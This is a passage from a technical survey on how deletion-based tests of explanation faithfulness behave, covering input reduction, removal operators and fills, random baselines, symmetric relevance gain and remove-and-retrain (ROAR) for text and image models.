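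Longpre and colleagues' better evidence is that the remnants are not arbitrary. Two copies of a model trained with different random seeds produced remnants that overlapped by 57.1%, compared with 13.8% for random fragments. Models also did much better on remnants from a differently trained model than on random fragments of the same length. On average, the remnants closed 46.6% of the performance gap between random fragments and full questions. The researchers suggest that remnants may contain useful signals that people don't recognise.

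Both explanations could be partly right. A model's top prediction may be well founded even when its confidence is far too high. The most common SQuAD remnant was an empty question, at 40% of the total. An empty question contains no signal, so the model must have found those answers from the paragraph alone, perhaps by selecting the phrase that people would be most likely to ask about.

### The score of a meaningless remnant

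If an explanation gives "did" as the rationale for the Tesla answer, its sufficiency is 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which counts as excellent. For the VQA question "What color is the flower?", the remaining word "flower?" has a sufficiency of 0.827 − 0.819 = 0.008, which also counts as excellent.

The human study measures whether people can answer from the remnant, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, so it doesn't show that these scores are wrong. Feng and colleagues themselves say that the fault on the Broncos question lies with the model, which gave "Broncos" a low importance, and that an attribution that left the word unhighlighted would reflect this correctly.

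That defence overrates the test. Suppose we ask the same model "Where did the Panthers practice for the Super Bowl?" and it correctly answers "San Jose State". Removing "Panthers" leaves the same words as removing "Broncos" did, so the model must then answer "Stanford University". Removing the team's name therefore changes the answer to the Panthers question but not the Broncos question, even though the model may use the name in both. The name seems unimportant in the Broncos question only because the answer happens to be the one the model gives when no team is named.

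Comprehensiveness doesn't solve this problem. For "Broncos" it is 0.90 − 0.92 = −0.02, which would normally mean that the word didn't matter.

A simple check is to run the model with the whole question removed. If the model still gave the same answer from the Tesla paragraph with a probability of 0.88 (an invented figure), the word "did" would have added only 0.03, and its excellent (low) sufficiency score would mostly reflect how the model responds to the paragraph alone. A low score accurately measures how the model responds to the fragment, but it is evidence about how the model handled the full question only if the model would not have given the same answer without any question.

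Optimising these scores can still produce sensible explanations. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, used beam search to find the word ranking with the highest comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaging each over every possible number of words. On a RoBERTa model that classifies the sentiment of film-review sentences, their rankings reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020, compared with 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME. In their examples, the top words are the ones a reader would choose, such as "stupid" and "ugly".

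They also trained models on data with random labels, in which an added word such as "terrible" or "excellent" was the only clue to the label. The search ranked the added word first every time. It did less well when the clues were small words such as "a" or "the" scattered through the sentence, but LIME and SHAP had trouble with those too.

The different results probably have two causes. Input reduction needs only one fragment that keeps the answer, whereas Zhou and Shah's ranking has to do well at every length and on both measures. A sentiment classifier also has no separate paragraph to rely on when its input is emptied, so a rationale's score has to come from the rationale itself. This can't fully explain the difference, because Feng and colleagues report similar results for input reduction on sentiment analysis.

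### Five per cent of the pixels

Image classifiers can also keep their predictions after most of the input is removed. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) removed pixels from CIFAR-10 photographs, starting with those whose removal least reduced the model's confidence, until only 5% remained. A ResNet classified 92.48% of the reduced images correctly, compared with 92.52% of the full ones. Its average confidence in its original label was 0.035 higher on the reduced images, so their average sufficiency was −0.035. Four people who tried to classify a sample of the reduced images got 19.2% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

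With a random 5% of the pixels, the same network's accuracy was 9.98%, no better than guessing. The network therefore keeps its prediction only on subsets that a search has picked from an enormous number of possibilities. Other networks mostly failed on these subsets. A second copy of one ResNet, trained in the same way, correctly classified only 25.8% of the first copy's remnants, compared with 94.8% for the first copy. For text, by contrast, Feng and colleagues found that a second SNLI model gave the same answer for 81.3% of a sample of remnants.

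Carter and colleagues argue that the remnants are real patterns in the data. New networks trained only on remnants classified 92.49% of the test remnants correctly. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the original network's predictions determined which pixels to keep, and that choice can itself reveal the label. Hsia and colleagues describe an extreme case in text, where a method always selects a full stop from positive texts and a comma from negative ones. A second classifier could infer the label from the punctuation, even though punctuation was never evidence for it. Choosing pixels at random avoids this problem. Networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels reached about 50% accuracy, which fits the retraining results of Hooker and colleagues but is not enough to explain 92%.

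On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed on average only 9% of an image to reach 90% confidence. In a photograph of a pizza, those pixels were mostly on the plate's edge and the table, and in one of a traffic light they were in the sky. Carter and colleagues conclude that if a model relies on such patterns, a faithful explanation ought to look like nonsense, and a method that favours sensible-looking explanations would hide the problem. This is right if the model does rely on them, but the poor transfer between two copies of the same network leaves open whether the networks rely on these pixels in full photographs or only respond to them when everything else is masked.

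The size of a remnant is not a reliable warning sign either. Carter and colleagues found smaller sufficient subsets for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) found the opposite with different networks in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*. They also found that the size and position of the subsets varied with the type of network.

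### Do current models still answer?

Predictions from recent models often survive, although the reasons vary. The closest present-day version of input reduction is *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), which shortened prompts containing worked examples while requiring the content of the model's output to stay the same. It removed 65.3% of the characters on average, and up to 87.3% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Smaller models tolerated less deletion. These prompts are repetitive, so the remaining text may have contained everything needed to produce the same output.

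Removing an entire image is a clearer case. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about images but supplied none. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. On six standard benchmarks, four models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy without the images.

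That second figure needs a correction for guessing, because one of the benchmarks consists of yes/no questions, which random guessing would get right half the time. The figure also compares average accuracy, whereas a deletion test checks whether the answer to each question stays the same. But guessing doesn't fully explain the result, because GPT-5.1 did worse on most types of question when the prompt said that the image was missing and told it to guess. So the result of removing an image can depend on whether the prompt mentions the removal.

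Results also depend heavily on the questions. In *HumanVQA* (2026), which gives answer options, models scored 57–94% with the image and 49–60% without it. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models answered 40–69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and 5–9% without it. Removing the image can therefore bring current models' accuracy close to zero on a benchmark built to require the image.

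*Seeing without Looking* (2026) gives an example of a label surviving by default. The model LLaVA answered 94% of 300 yes/no questions correctly with the images, but without them it answered "no" every time and scored 50%. With the images, it had correctly answered "no" to 96% of the questions whose answer was "no". Those answers all stayed the same when the images were removed, so a test that checks only the label would count an empty image as sufficient for each of them.

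Models can also reconstruct what the tester removed. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the answer options without the question. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions. Some models' written reasoning included a guess at the missing question. These guesses matched the real question's meaning 83% of the time when the final answer was correct and 9% of the time when it was wrong. Balepur and colleagues treat the written reasoning as only soft evidence of how the models reached their answers, but it supports their view that answering from partial input is not always a flaw.

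In other cases the prediction survives because the model has memorised the question. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B answered 2.4% correctly. On newly published problems Qwen's accuracy was 2.0%, so its success on the old ones came from its training data.

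A model can complete a problem correctly without having memorised it. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, used similar tests on seven models and found that they could often predict a short missing ending from the words before it. When the models were given 80% of each recent competition problem, 8.6% of their completions matched the original exactly, which would wrongly suggest memorisation. When they were given 60%, none did, so this error doesn't explain the Qwen result.

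Deletion tests depend on the removed information being unavailable to the model. If the model can infer or remember the missing words, deleting them does not remove the evidence. A stable answer then shows little about which words the model used when it had the full text.

### Training a model to be unsure

Feng and colleagues tried to correct the behaviour by continuing to train their models on reduced inputs. The new objective rewards two things:

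total over full inputs of log f(correct label | input) + λ × total over reduced inputs of H

H is the entropy of the model's output, which is highest when the model gives every label the same probability, and λ sets the weight of the entropy term. The models learned to stay accurate on full inputs and to make low-confidence predictions on remnants. Accuracy on full inputs barely changed, going from 77.41 to 78.03 on SQuAD, and the average SQuAD remnant grew from 2.27 words to 4.97. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Human accuracy on SQuAD remnants rose from 31.72 to 51.61. The same training on randomly shortened inputs didn't lengthen the remnants, so the training had to use the particular fragments that had produced misplaced confidence.

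Longpre and colleagues tested a simplified version on six datasets. Accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 points on the dataset used for training, but by 2.7 points on other question-answering datasets. The effect varied a lot between datasets. These results are some evidence that the remnants contain signals that help with unfamiliar questions, and that training a model not to rely on them can reduce its accuracy.

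Newer work trains models to decline. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training doesn't. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The best model that ignores the image has a training loss higher than the best possible one by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

In visual question answering, when answers are easy to predict from questions, the image adds little information once the question is known, so training barely penalises a model for ignoring images. Training data also contain no missing images, so nothing in the loss affects how a model responds when the image is missing.

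The method shows each training question with the right image, a blank image and two kinds of wrong image, and teaches the model to decline to answer unless the image is right. Across 15 trained versions of ten models, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. But the training also made models sometimes decline when the image was right. One model did this 3.5–25.0% of the time, depending on the random seed.

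A model can detect that a question is missing a premise and still answer it. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found that recent reasoning models declined to answer only 18.6–41.4% of such questions. After ordinary reinforcement learning on these questions, one Qwen3 model's reasoning mentioned the missing premise 77.8% of the time, but the model declined only 63.6% of the time. Gu and colleagues then trained models to decide whether a question is answerable before starting to solve it. These models declined nearly every time they detected a missing premise.

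This training makes models safer to use, but it doesn't necessarily make deletion tests easier to interpret. Like the wrapper built by Hsia and colleagues, a model that has learned to decline blank images will show a large drop when a tester blanks the image, even if it used the image very little before. If the model also becomes unsure about fragments that contain all its evidence, good rationales will fail the sufficiency test, as they did when the ranker rejected the Madrid document for "Where is".

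## How much does the verdict depend on how parts are removed?

Each removal operator gives the model a different reduced input. Two researchers who test the same explanation of the same model with different operators may therefore reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

### Five ways to remove the same words

Hase and colleagues measured the effect of the removal operator by holding everything else fixed. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related language model, on two datasets: SNLI and SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with sentiment labels. They then picked 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in each text at random, removed those same tokens in five ways, and recorded how far accuracy fell:

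- Attention masking leaves the tokens in place but stops the network from reading them.
- The mask token puts a placeholder where each token stood.
- Slicing out cuts the tokens and closes the gap, as ERASER does.
- The zero vector replaces the numbers that represent each token inside the network with zeros.
- Marginalising fills the gaps with words that a language model considers likely, and combines the classifier's answers over several fillings.

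Attention masking and the mask token reduced accuracy the least. On SST-2, BERT was up to 10.45 points less accurate with zero vectors than with mask tokens. On the same dataset, RoBERTa was up to 4.72 points less accurate with slicing out than with attention masking. Marginalising was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best removal method.

Since every operator removed the same tokens, Hase and colleagues attribute these gaps to how far out of distribution each one pushed the text. That is convincing for the operators that add no new words. But marginalising fills the gaps with likely words, which may add some praise to a hostile review when most of it is replaced. The classifier could then be right about the new text and still be scored as wrong about the original. So the poor result for marginalising isn't good evidence that its texts were the furthest out of distribution.

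The gaps nearly vanished for BERT models that had also trained on reduced inputs, though attention masking still beat zero vectors by 2.23 points when 80% of the tokens were removed. This supports the view that most of the original differences arose because the models were unfamiliar with reduced inputs. However, the check covered only SNLI and left out marginalising, which was too slow to use in training.

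The experiment shows how large the operator's effect can be, but not whether it changes which explanation ranks first. If an operator lowered every score by 10 points, the ranking of explanations would stay the same.

### Fills that reorder image explanations

*Back to the Baseline* tested this on image classifiers. The study ran the deletion test with 11 different fills to score more than 15 attribution methods, using a ResNet-50 and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Some fills were noise and some were a single value, such as zero or the average colour. Others shuffled the image's own pixels or scrambled part of its frequency spectrum, which describes its mix of coarse and fine detail.

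The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the fill, and the same happened with a vision transformer. Someone could often make a preferred method win by choosing the fill. However, the paper describes the instability in terms of rank, so some swaps may be between methods with nearly equal scores.

A neural network is not necessary for this effect. The paper proves that the best attribution can depend on the operator even for a linear model, and an example with two features is enough to see why. Let the score be

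f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂

and let the input be x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5, so the score is 3 + 5 = 8. The plain gradient ranks features by their weights, which are 3 and 1, so it puts x₁ first. Gradient-times-input multiplies each weight by the feature's value, which gives 3 and 5, so it puts x₂ first. The table shows what happens to the score when the tester alters one feature:

| What the tester does | Score after altering x₁ | Score after altering x₂ | Larger change |
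|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the value with 0 | 5 | 3 | x₂ |
| Adds noise between 0 and 1 (average ½) | 9.5 | 8.5 | x₁ |
| Replaces the value with −2 | −1 | 1 | x₁ |

When removed features are set to zero, gradient-times-input gets the better deletion score, and the proof holds for every linear model. Removing a feature early also removes its contribution from every later step, so the area under the curve is smallest when the features with the largest contributions are removed first. In a linear model, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion (which removes one part at a time and records the drop) rank features the same way as gradient-times-input, so all four tie for the best score.

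According to the paper's proposition, the plain gradient gets the lowest deletion score when noise is added, but the numbers above don't quite support this. The noise averages +½, so adding it to any feature with a positive weight raises the score on average. Altering x₁ first gives 9.5 and then 10, while altering x₂ first gives 8.5 and then 10, which is the lower curve. The plain gradient therefore finds the order that changes the score fastest, not the order with the lowest deletion score. The two orders would be the same if the noise were negative on average. The main conclusion holds, because the operator still determines which ranking looks better.

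A defender of deletion tests could reply that adding noise doesn't remove anything. The original value is still there, and the test measures how sensitive the model is to a nudge. That is a fair point about the noise, but the last row of the table (an addition to the paper's example) replaces the value outright and still reverses the order. When the tester replaces feature i with a constant c, the score falls by

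wᵢ(xᵢ − c)

where wᵢ is the feature's weight. The fill c is part of the quantity that the test measures. No choice of c is neutral, because a feature's contribution is always relative to whatever takes its place.

### Removing information without making the image strange

*Back to the Baseline* proposes that a good fill should remove information and keep the image close to the training data. The team measured removal by how far the network's raw class scores fell, and closeness by the distance between the network's internal representations of the altered image and the nearest training image.

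No standard fill both removed the content well and preserved the picture's structure. Fills that ignore the rest of the picture destroy the content but break the structure, while fills that match their surroundings keep the structure only by carrying over information about the image. When the team gave a ResNet-50 pictures made entirely of fill, it still predicted some class with high confidence for most of them.

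They propose computing a separate fill for each network. They search for an image that produces zeros in the network's second-last layer, so that the last layer receives no signal. During the search, they fix the strength of each frequency at the dataset average and change only how the frequencies line up, which keeps the image somewhat like a photograph.

This fill achieved a better balance than the standard ones, but it had an advantage on the removal measure because zeros in the second-to-last layer keep the class scores low by construction. Also, an image that is empty as a whole may not be empty when the tester pastes a piece of it into a photograph.

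The insertion test's ranking of methods on the ResNet-50 hardly changed with the fill. But insertion starts from a picture made entirely of fill, and the team found that on average 80% of its score came from strongly out-of-distribution images, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from images fairly close to real ones.

Most of the area under a curve comes from where the probability is high. In a deletion test, that is at the start, when the photograph is almost intact. In an insertion test, a good explanation makes the probability rise early, when most of the picture is still fill. If the probability jumps to 0.9 once a tenth of the pixels are in place and then stays there, half of the total area comes from pictures missing between 45% and 90% of their pixels.

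Insertion scores may therefore be stable because they mostly reward methods that quickly make the input resemble the network's training data. A stable ranking is useful only if it reflects how well the methods identify the parts of the input that the network relies on.

Despite these results, the old fills remain standard. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, use zeros for deletion and blur for insertion. They also train a network to produce attributions that directly optimise the area under deletion and insertion curves. Their attributions scored well on other measures too, including how little they change when the input changes slightly. But with this kind of training, the choice of fill affects the explanation itself as well as its score.

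### Comparing with randomly chosen parts

One way to correct for a harsh operator is to compare the explanation with a random baseline, using the same operator for both.

*An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) shows why this comparison matters. The researchers trained BERT classifiers on one collection of reviews and explained the classifiers' predictions on others. They expected explanations to be less faithful on unfamiliar reviews, but many of the faithfulness scores went up. The table shows comprehensiveness scores for a classifier trained on Yelp reviews. The researchers adjusted the scale using the classifier's response to an empty input. Like DeepSHAP, the attribution method DeepLift relies on a reference input.

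| Reviews in the test | DeepLift | Random words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

DeepLift's advantage over random words doesn't change on unfamiliar text, because both scores rise by the same amount. When a classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments was tested on grocery reviews, random words scored 0.27 and attention weights scored 0.22. Attention weights multiplied by their gradients scored 0.51 in the same test, so a method can still score well above random words.

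A single random draw is a poor baseline because it may be lucky or unlucky. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, write the usual correction as

adjusted score = q(e) − average of q(r₁), …, q(r_K)

where q is the test score, e the explanation and r₁ to r_K are random rankings. They propose subtracting the score of the explanation's own ranking in reverse order instead. If a ranking is good, its reverse should be bad, so a wide gap suggests that the explanation is better than most alternatives.

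The experiment used a dataset with ten features, few enough to score all 3,628,800 possible rankings for an input. Adjusting the scores can change the original order of the explanations. Subtracting the score of the reversed ranking preserved that order for 85% of pairs on average. Random rankings needed more than six draws to do as well, and each draw requires another run of the test. The advantage was much smaller for large photographs when the tester removed single pixels instead of patches.

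Beating an average random selection is also a fairly weak test. Hase and colleagues let LIME and their search through random rationales each run the model about 1,000 times. The random search beat LIME on sufficiency, where lower is better, in nine of ten comparisons. On SNLI, LIME scored 20.00 points and the random search −1.54. The result shows how easily a search can find fragments that score well on the test, much as input reduction did, even though those fragments are not better explanations than LIME's.

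### Two operators on seven language models

*ICE* (Intervention-Consistent Explanation; Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) combines the random baseline with two removal operators. One deletes the words outside the rationale, and the other replaces them with words from other texts in the dataset, excluding words that would reveal a label.

They explain the method with the text "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model calls positive with a score of 0.78. The rationale is "gorgeous" and "seductive". With no text at all, the model still gives "positive" a score of 0.50, so they count only what the text adds to that:

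retention = (score with the rationale − score when empty) / (full score − score when empty)

For the same model, text and rationale, retention here depends on how the other words are removed. Cutting them gives a score of 0.72, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.22 / 0.28, or 79%. Filling the gaps instead changes the input to "gorgeous a seductive an" and the score to 0.61, so retention is 0.11 / 0.28, or 39%.

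A model might give the same answer about Tesla and Astor's money without being given any question. Subtracting the empty score addresses that problem, but not the difference between operators.

Next they draw 50 random sets of words of the same size and count how many the rationale beats. This win rate is 92% with cutting and 68% with filling. It falls by much less than retention does, presumably because the filler words also hurt the random sets, which offsets part of their effect on the rationale. Basu and Chakraborty call the first result faithful and the second weakly faithful, although both would count as faithful by their cut-off of 60%.

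They applied the method to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using four English datasets and two kinds of attribution, attention weights and gradients. The rationale was always the top 20% of tokens. These are some of the win rates for attention weights:

| Model and dataset | Cutting | Filling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 77.3% | 77.5% |
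| Llama 3.2, long film reviews (IMDB) | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| GPT-2, film-review sentences (SST-2) | 60.6% | 52.4% |

For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, the win rates under the two operators differ by 44 percentage points, so the same explanation looks excellent with one and worse than random with the other. Which operator gives the higher win rate also varies. On long reviews, filling does for most models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest this is because cutting most of a long review leaves a badly damaged text, while filling keeps its natural length.

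Most verdicts stayed the same when the removal operator changed. A win rate above 55% counts as positive evidence, and changing the operator moved the result across that threshold in 5 of 28 comparisons for attention weights. On short texts, the median gap between the two operators was 1.7 points. The choice between them therefore usually makes little difference, but a developer with one model and one dataset can't tell in advance whether theirs will be an exception.

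With cutting, explanations did worse than random in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method. Gradients were the attribution method in 14 of these. In several examples, the gradient explanation included the "a" at the start of the sentence but not "gorgeous". Half of the 18 had win rates below 45%, but a few were so close to 50% (one was 49.6%) that they are better described as no different from random. Raw comprehensiveness or sufficiency scores would not have shown how the explanations compared with random ones.

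Basu and Chakraborty also compared raw scores with win rates on the written reasoning of ten larger models. In this test, the tester removes some of the reasoning steps and asks the model for its answer again. Ten models, six tasks and two measures gave 120 settings. A raw score in the style of ERASER counted as positive above 0.5, and a win rate counted as positive above 55%. The two verdicts disagreed in 53 settings (44%), and in 49 of those the raw score was positive and the win rate was not. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on common-sense questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95 but the win rate was 19%, because removing random steps disrupted the answer at least as badly.

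The exact figure of 44% depends on the two cut-offs. When the parts are steps of an argument, the chosen steps may all matter even if the win rate is near 50%. If a calculation needs every step, removing random steps does as much damage as removing the chosen ones. The random baseline tests only whether the chosen parts matter more than others.

### What the random baseline cannot correct

The win rates for Llama 3.2 differ by 44 points even though they already include a random baseline. The gap can be wider with a badly chosen removal method. For GPT-2 on film-review sentences, attention weights had a win rate of 59.8% when Basu and Chakraborty cut words, but only 12.9% when they replaced words with an "unknown word" token.

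If the placeholder lowered every score by the same amount, the win rate would stay near 60%, because the rationale and the random sets would be affected equally. It fell far below 50%, so the damage must depend on which words remain. A random baseline corrects for the average damage that an operator does, but not for damage that falls mainly on the parts that one explanation selects.

Basu and Chakraborty exclude masking for models of this type because it makes the models' outputs degenerate. That is sensible, but it requires knowing how the models work. The win rates alone don't show which operator is faulty.

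Images have the same problem when one explanation highlights scattered pixels and another highlights a solid patch. A random baseline also can't supply information that the test didn't collect. In the search experiment, random alignments showed that the necessity test was weak under deletion, but most comparisons still ended in a tie.

### Scoring both ends of the ranking

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, try to cancel the effect of the removal method by using a different score. They tested several attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs in 40 set-ups, which combined five fills, four patch sizes and two versions of a ResNet-50. The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods when the most important patches were removed first, and 23 when the least important were removed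 first.

Some of these changes affected which method ranked highest. Of three well-known methods, integrated gradients ranked highest when the tester removed important patches first and filled the holes from another photograph, but lowest when a generative model filled the holes.

The researchers also removed random patches and measured how well the network's original classification held up. The choice of fill caused the most variation, with a typical spread of 0.188 on a scale from 0 to 1. The spread was 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the choice of network and 0.037 for the shape of the patches. Even two networks with the same architecture gave different results. One had been trained on heavily altered images and had learned to ignore plain patches, so a fill that disrupted the other's predictions had little effect on it.

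The proposed score uses three areas under the probability curve: M when the most important parts are removed first, L when the least important are removed first, and R when parts are removed in random order. A good explanation has a low M and a high L. Its two gains over the random order are R − M and L − R.

M can't fall below 0, so the gain from removing important parts first is at most R. L can't exceed 1, so the other gain is at most 1 − R. With a harsh fill, R might be 0.2, which leaves little room to tell methods apart by removing the important parts first and plenty of room at the other end. A mild fill has the opposite effect. Adding the two gains gives the symmetric relevance gain:

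(R − M) + (L − R) = L − M

R cancels out, and the best possible score is 1 whatever the fill. Eiras-Franco and colleagues get the same difference for this kind of test by subtracting the score of the reversed ranking. Wang and Wang used this difference as the main score for TRACE.

The number of different rankings fell to 7, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring methods low on the list. The score of one method, layer-wise relevance propagation, also varied much less across the 40 set-ups. Its variance was 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the separate gains but 0.0005 for their sum.

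*Back to the Baseline* disputes that this solves the problem. The team computed the symmetric measure for 12 attribution methods and 10 fills, and found that its rankings were as unstable as those from deletion and insertion. They think the earlier result looked better because Blücher and colleagues used only fills that remove relatively little information.

The linear example supports the objection, because L and M still depend on the fill even though R cancels. For the ranking that puts x₂ first, filling with zeros gives scores of 3 and then 0 when the most important feature is removed first, and 5 and then 0 when the least important is removed first. The total difference is 5 − 3 = 2, which favours this ranking. With a fill of −2, the scores are 1 and then −8 in the first case, and −1 and then −8 in the second. The total difference is −1 − 1 = −2, so the opposite ranking scores better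 on the symmetric measure.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The later study compared more methods, so more pairs could swap ranks, and rank changes don't show how close the scores were. The symmetric measure probably does reduce disagreement between commonly used fills, but subtraction can't achieve everything the name "decoupling" implies.

Whether the choice of fill changes the ranking also depends on how far apart the methods score. Some attribution methods use a fill of their own, and Blücher and colleagues checked whether they do better when the test uses the same one. Shapley values scored 0.47 on the symmetric measure when the explanation and the test both used a fill that extends the surrounding pixels into the hole. The score fell to 0.40 when the explanation used the average colour instead, which was the worst mismatch they tried. That was still higher than the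 0.35 scored by the best method that didn't remove parts.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results from at least two removal operators and a random baseline, and treating any gap between the operators as uncertainty about the explanation. Agreement is stronger evidence when the operators have different faults. Black squares and grey squares could both add the same unnatural pattern to a photograph, so a tester learns little from their agreement. Cutting words from a sentence breaks its grammar, while filling the gaps can add misleading words, so a result that holds under both methods is less likely to be due to either fault.

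## Does retraining the model repair the test?

However a tester removes parts of an input, the result differs from the whole inputs the model was trained on. Researchers have therefore also tried training models on reduced inputs. Some train new models for each explanation method, some train the original model this way in advance, and some train a separate model only to judge explanations. Training removes much of the mismatch, but the score may then describe a different model from the one the tester wanted to explain.

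### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues, whose retrained networks coped well with photographs that had lost 90% of their pixels, used the same idea to test explanations. They call the procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Use an attribution method to score every pixel in every training and test image.
3. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the average colour. Make further versions of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
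4. Train new networks from scratch on each altered training set, and measure their accuracy on test images altered in the same way.
5. Compare the result with the accuracy after removing random pixels.

Low accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method, because it means that little information about the label was left. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three collections of photographs and trained five networks for each setting. They also tried the reverse, in which the new networks see only the highest-scoring pixels and high accuracy is good. The table gives some of their results for ImageNet:

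| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy without the top 90% | Accuracy with only the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 63.53% | 63.60% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 65.79% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 67.63% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 70.38% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 71.03% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 63.25% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 53.38% |

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) are common methods, but all three did worse than random order in the removal test. They also did worse than a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute heat-maps for 15 noisy copies of the image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the heat-maps and VarGrad takes their variance.

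The ranking of methods nearly reverses when the test keeps the pixels rated most important instead of removing them. Guided backpropagation ranked worst when those pixels were removed and best when they were kept, and VarGrad ranked the opposite way. Hooker and colleagues consider keeping pixels the weaker test because it separates the methods less.

Networks trained on the top tenth of pixels ranked by guided backpropagation reached 71.03% accuracy, and networks trained on the bottom tenth reached 70.38%. A random tenth gave only about 63.5%. If the ranking simply sorted pixels by how useful they were, the bottom tenth should have given lower accuracy than a random tenth.

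*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) points out that ROAR has a weakness, because the pattern of removed pixels may itself reveal the label.

### Is the new network a fair substitute?

ROAR doesn't need the persistence assumption, because the original network never labels a reduced image. It measures the accuracy of retrained networks instead, and Hsia and colleagues object that these are not the network we wanted to explain.

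Hooker and colleagues accept that the retrained networks differ from the original, but argue that the result is still informative. If the retrained networks do badly without certain pixels, those pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy stays high, either the pixels were uninformative or the same information is available elsewhere in the image.

This reply depends on the old and new networks using similar evidence. Suppose every photograph of a reindeer shows both antlers and snow, and the original network uses only the antlers. If a heat-map correctly highlights the antlers, deleting the highlighted pixels leaves the snow in place, so new networks learn to use the snow and accuracy stays high. A heat-map that also highlighted the snow would score better, even though the original network ignored it.

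ROAR therefore tests whether an explanation finds everything in the data that helps to predict the label. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, makes this criticism and adds that a trained model is not guaranteed to use all the relevant features. A developer could reasonably use ROAR to learn what information a dataset contains, but it is much less suitable for finding out why a particular network classified a particular photograph as a reindeer.

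### Recomputing the explanation after each cut

In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted ROAR to text and tried to solve the problem of duplicated evidence. Their example is the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." A model might rely on "great" and ignore "liked", in which case an explanation that marks "great" as important is right. But when ROAR masks "great", a new model can still recognise the review as positive from the second sentence, so the explanation looks unfaithful.

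Recursive ROAR computes the explanation again after each round of masking and retraining. Once "great" is masked, the new model has to use "liked", so a faithful explanation method should now highlight "liked", and the next round masks it. On Hooker and colleagues' artificial dataset with 16 features, Recursive ROAR matched the ideal order of removal when the weights of a linear model served as the explanation, while ordinary ROAR did worse.

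They summarise the result in one number by comparing three levels of performance. Suppose a model reaches 80% when random words are masked, 65% when words chosen using the explanation are masked, and 50% when every word is masked. The explanation has lowered performance by 15 points more than random masking, out of a possible 30, so it scores 50%. The full measure does the same calculation with the areas between the performance curves, from no masking to complete masking. A negative score means that the chosen words mattered less than random ones.

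Madsen and colleagues tested four attribution methods on eight datasets, using RoBERTa and an LSTM, an older type of network. No method was best in every case. On the sentence pairs in SNLI, integrated gradients scored 56.7% for RoBERTa but −13.9% for the LSTM, where attention weights scored 36.5%. On a synthetic set of questions about short stories, integrated gradients scored −27.9% for RoBERTa, though with a very wide margin of error.

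The recursion changed the results on long medical records, which often repeat information. On a dataset of patients with diabetes, the gradient method beat random masking only in the recursive version. But this version is even further from testing a single model than ordinary ROAR, because each round uses explanations of a newly trained model. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that it evaluates how well a method suits an architecture and a task, not whether an explanation of one trained model is faithful.

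### The word "bad" and the sign issue

Recursive ROAR does not stop the deletions from leaking the label. In another example from Madsen and colleagues, an explanation marks "bad" as strong evidence that a review is negative. The tester masks "bad" in negative reviews but not in positive ones, where it counts against the label. In the altered data, "bad" becomes a sign of a positive review. New models can learn this, so their accuracy may rise as the tester masks more words.

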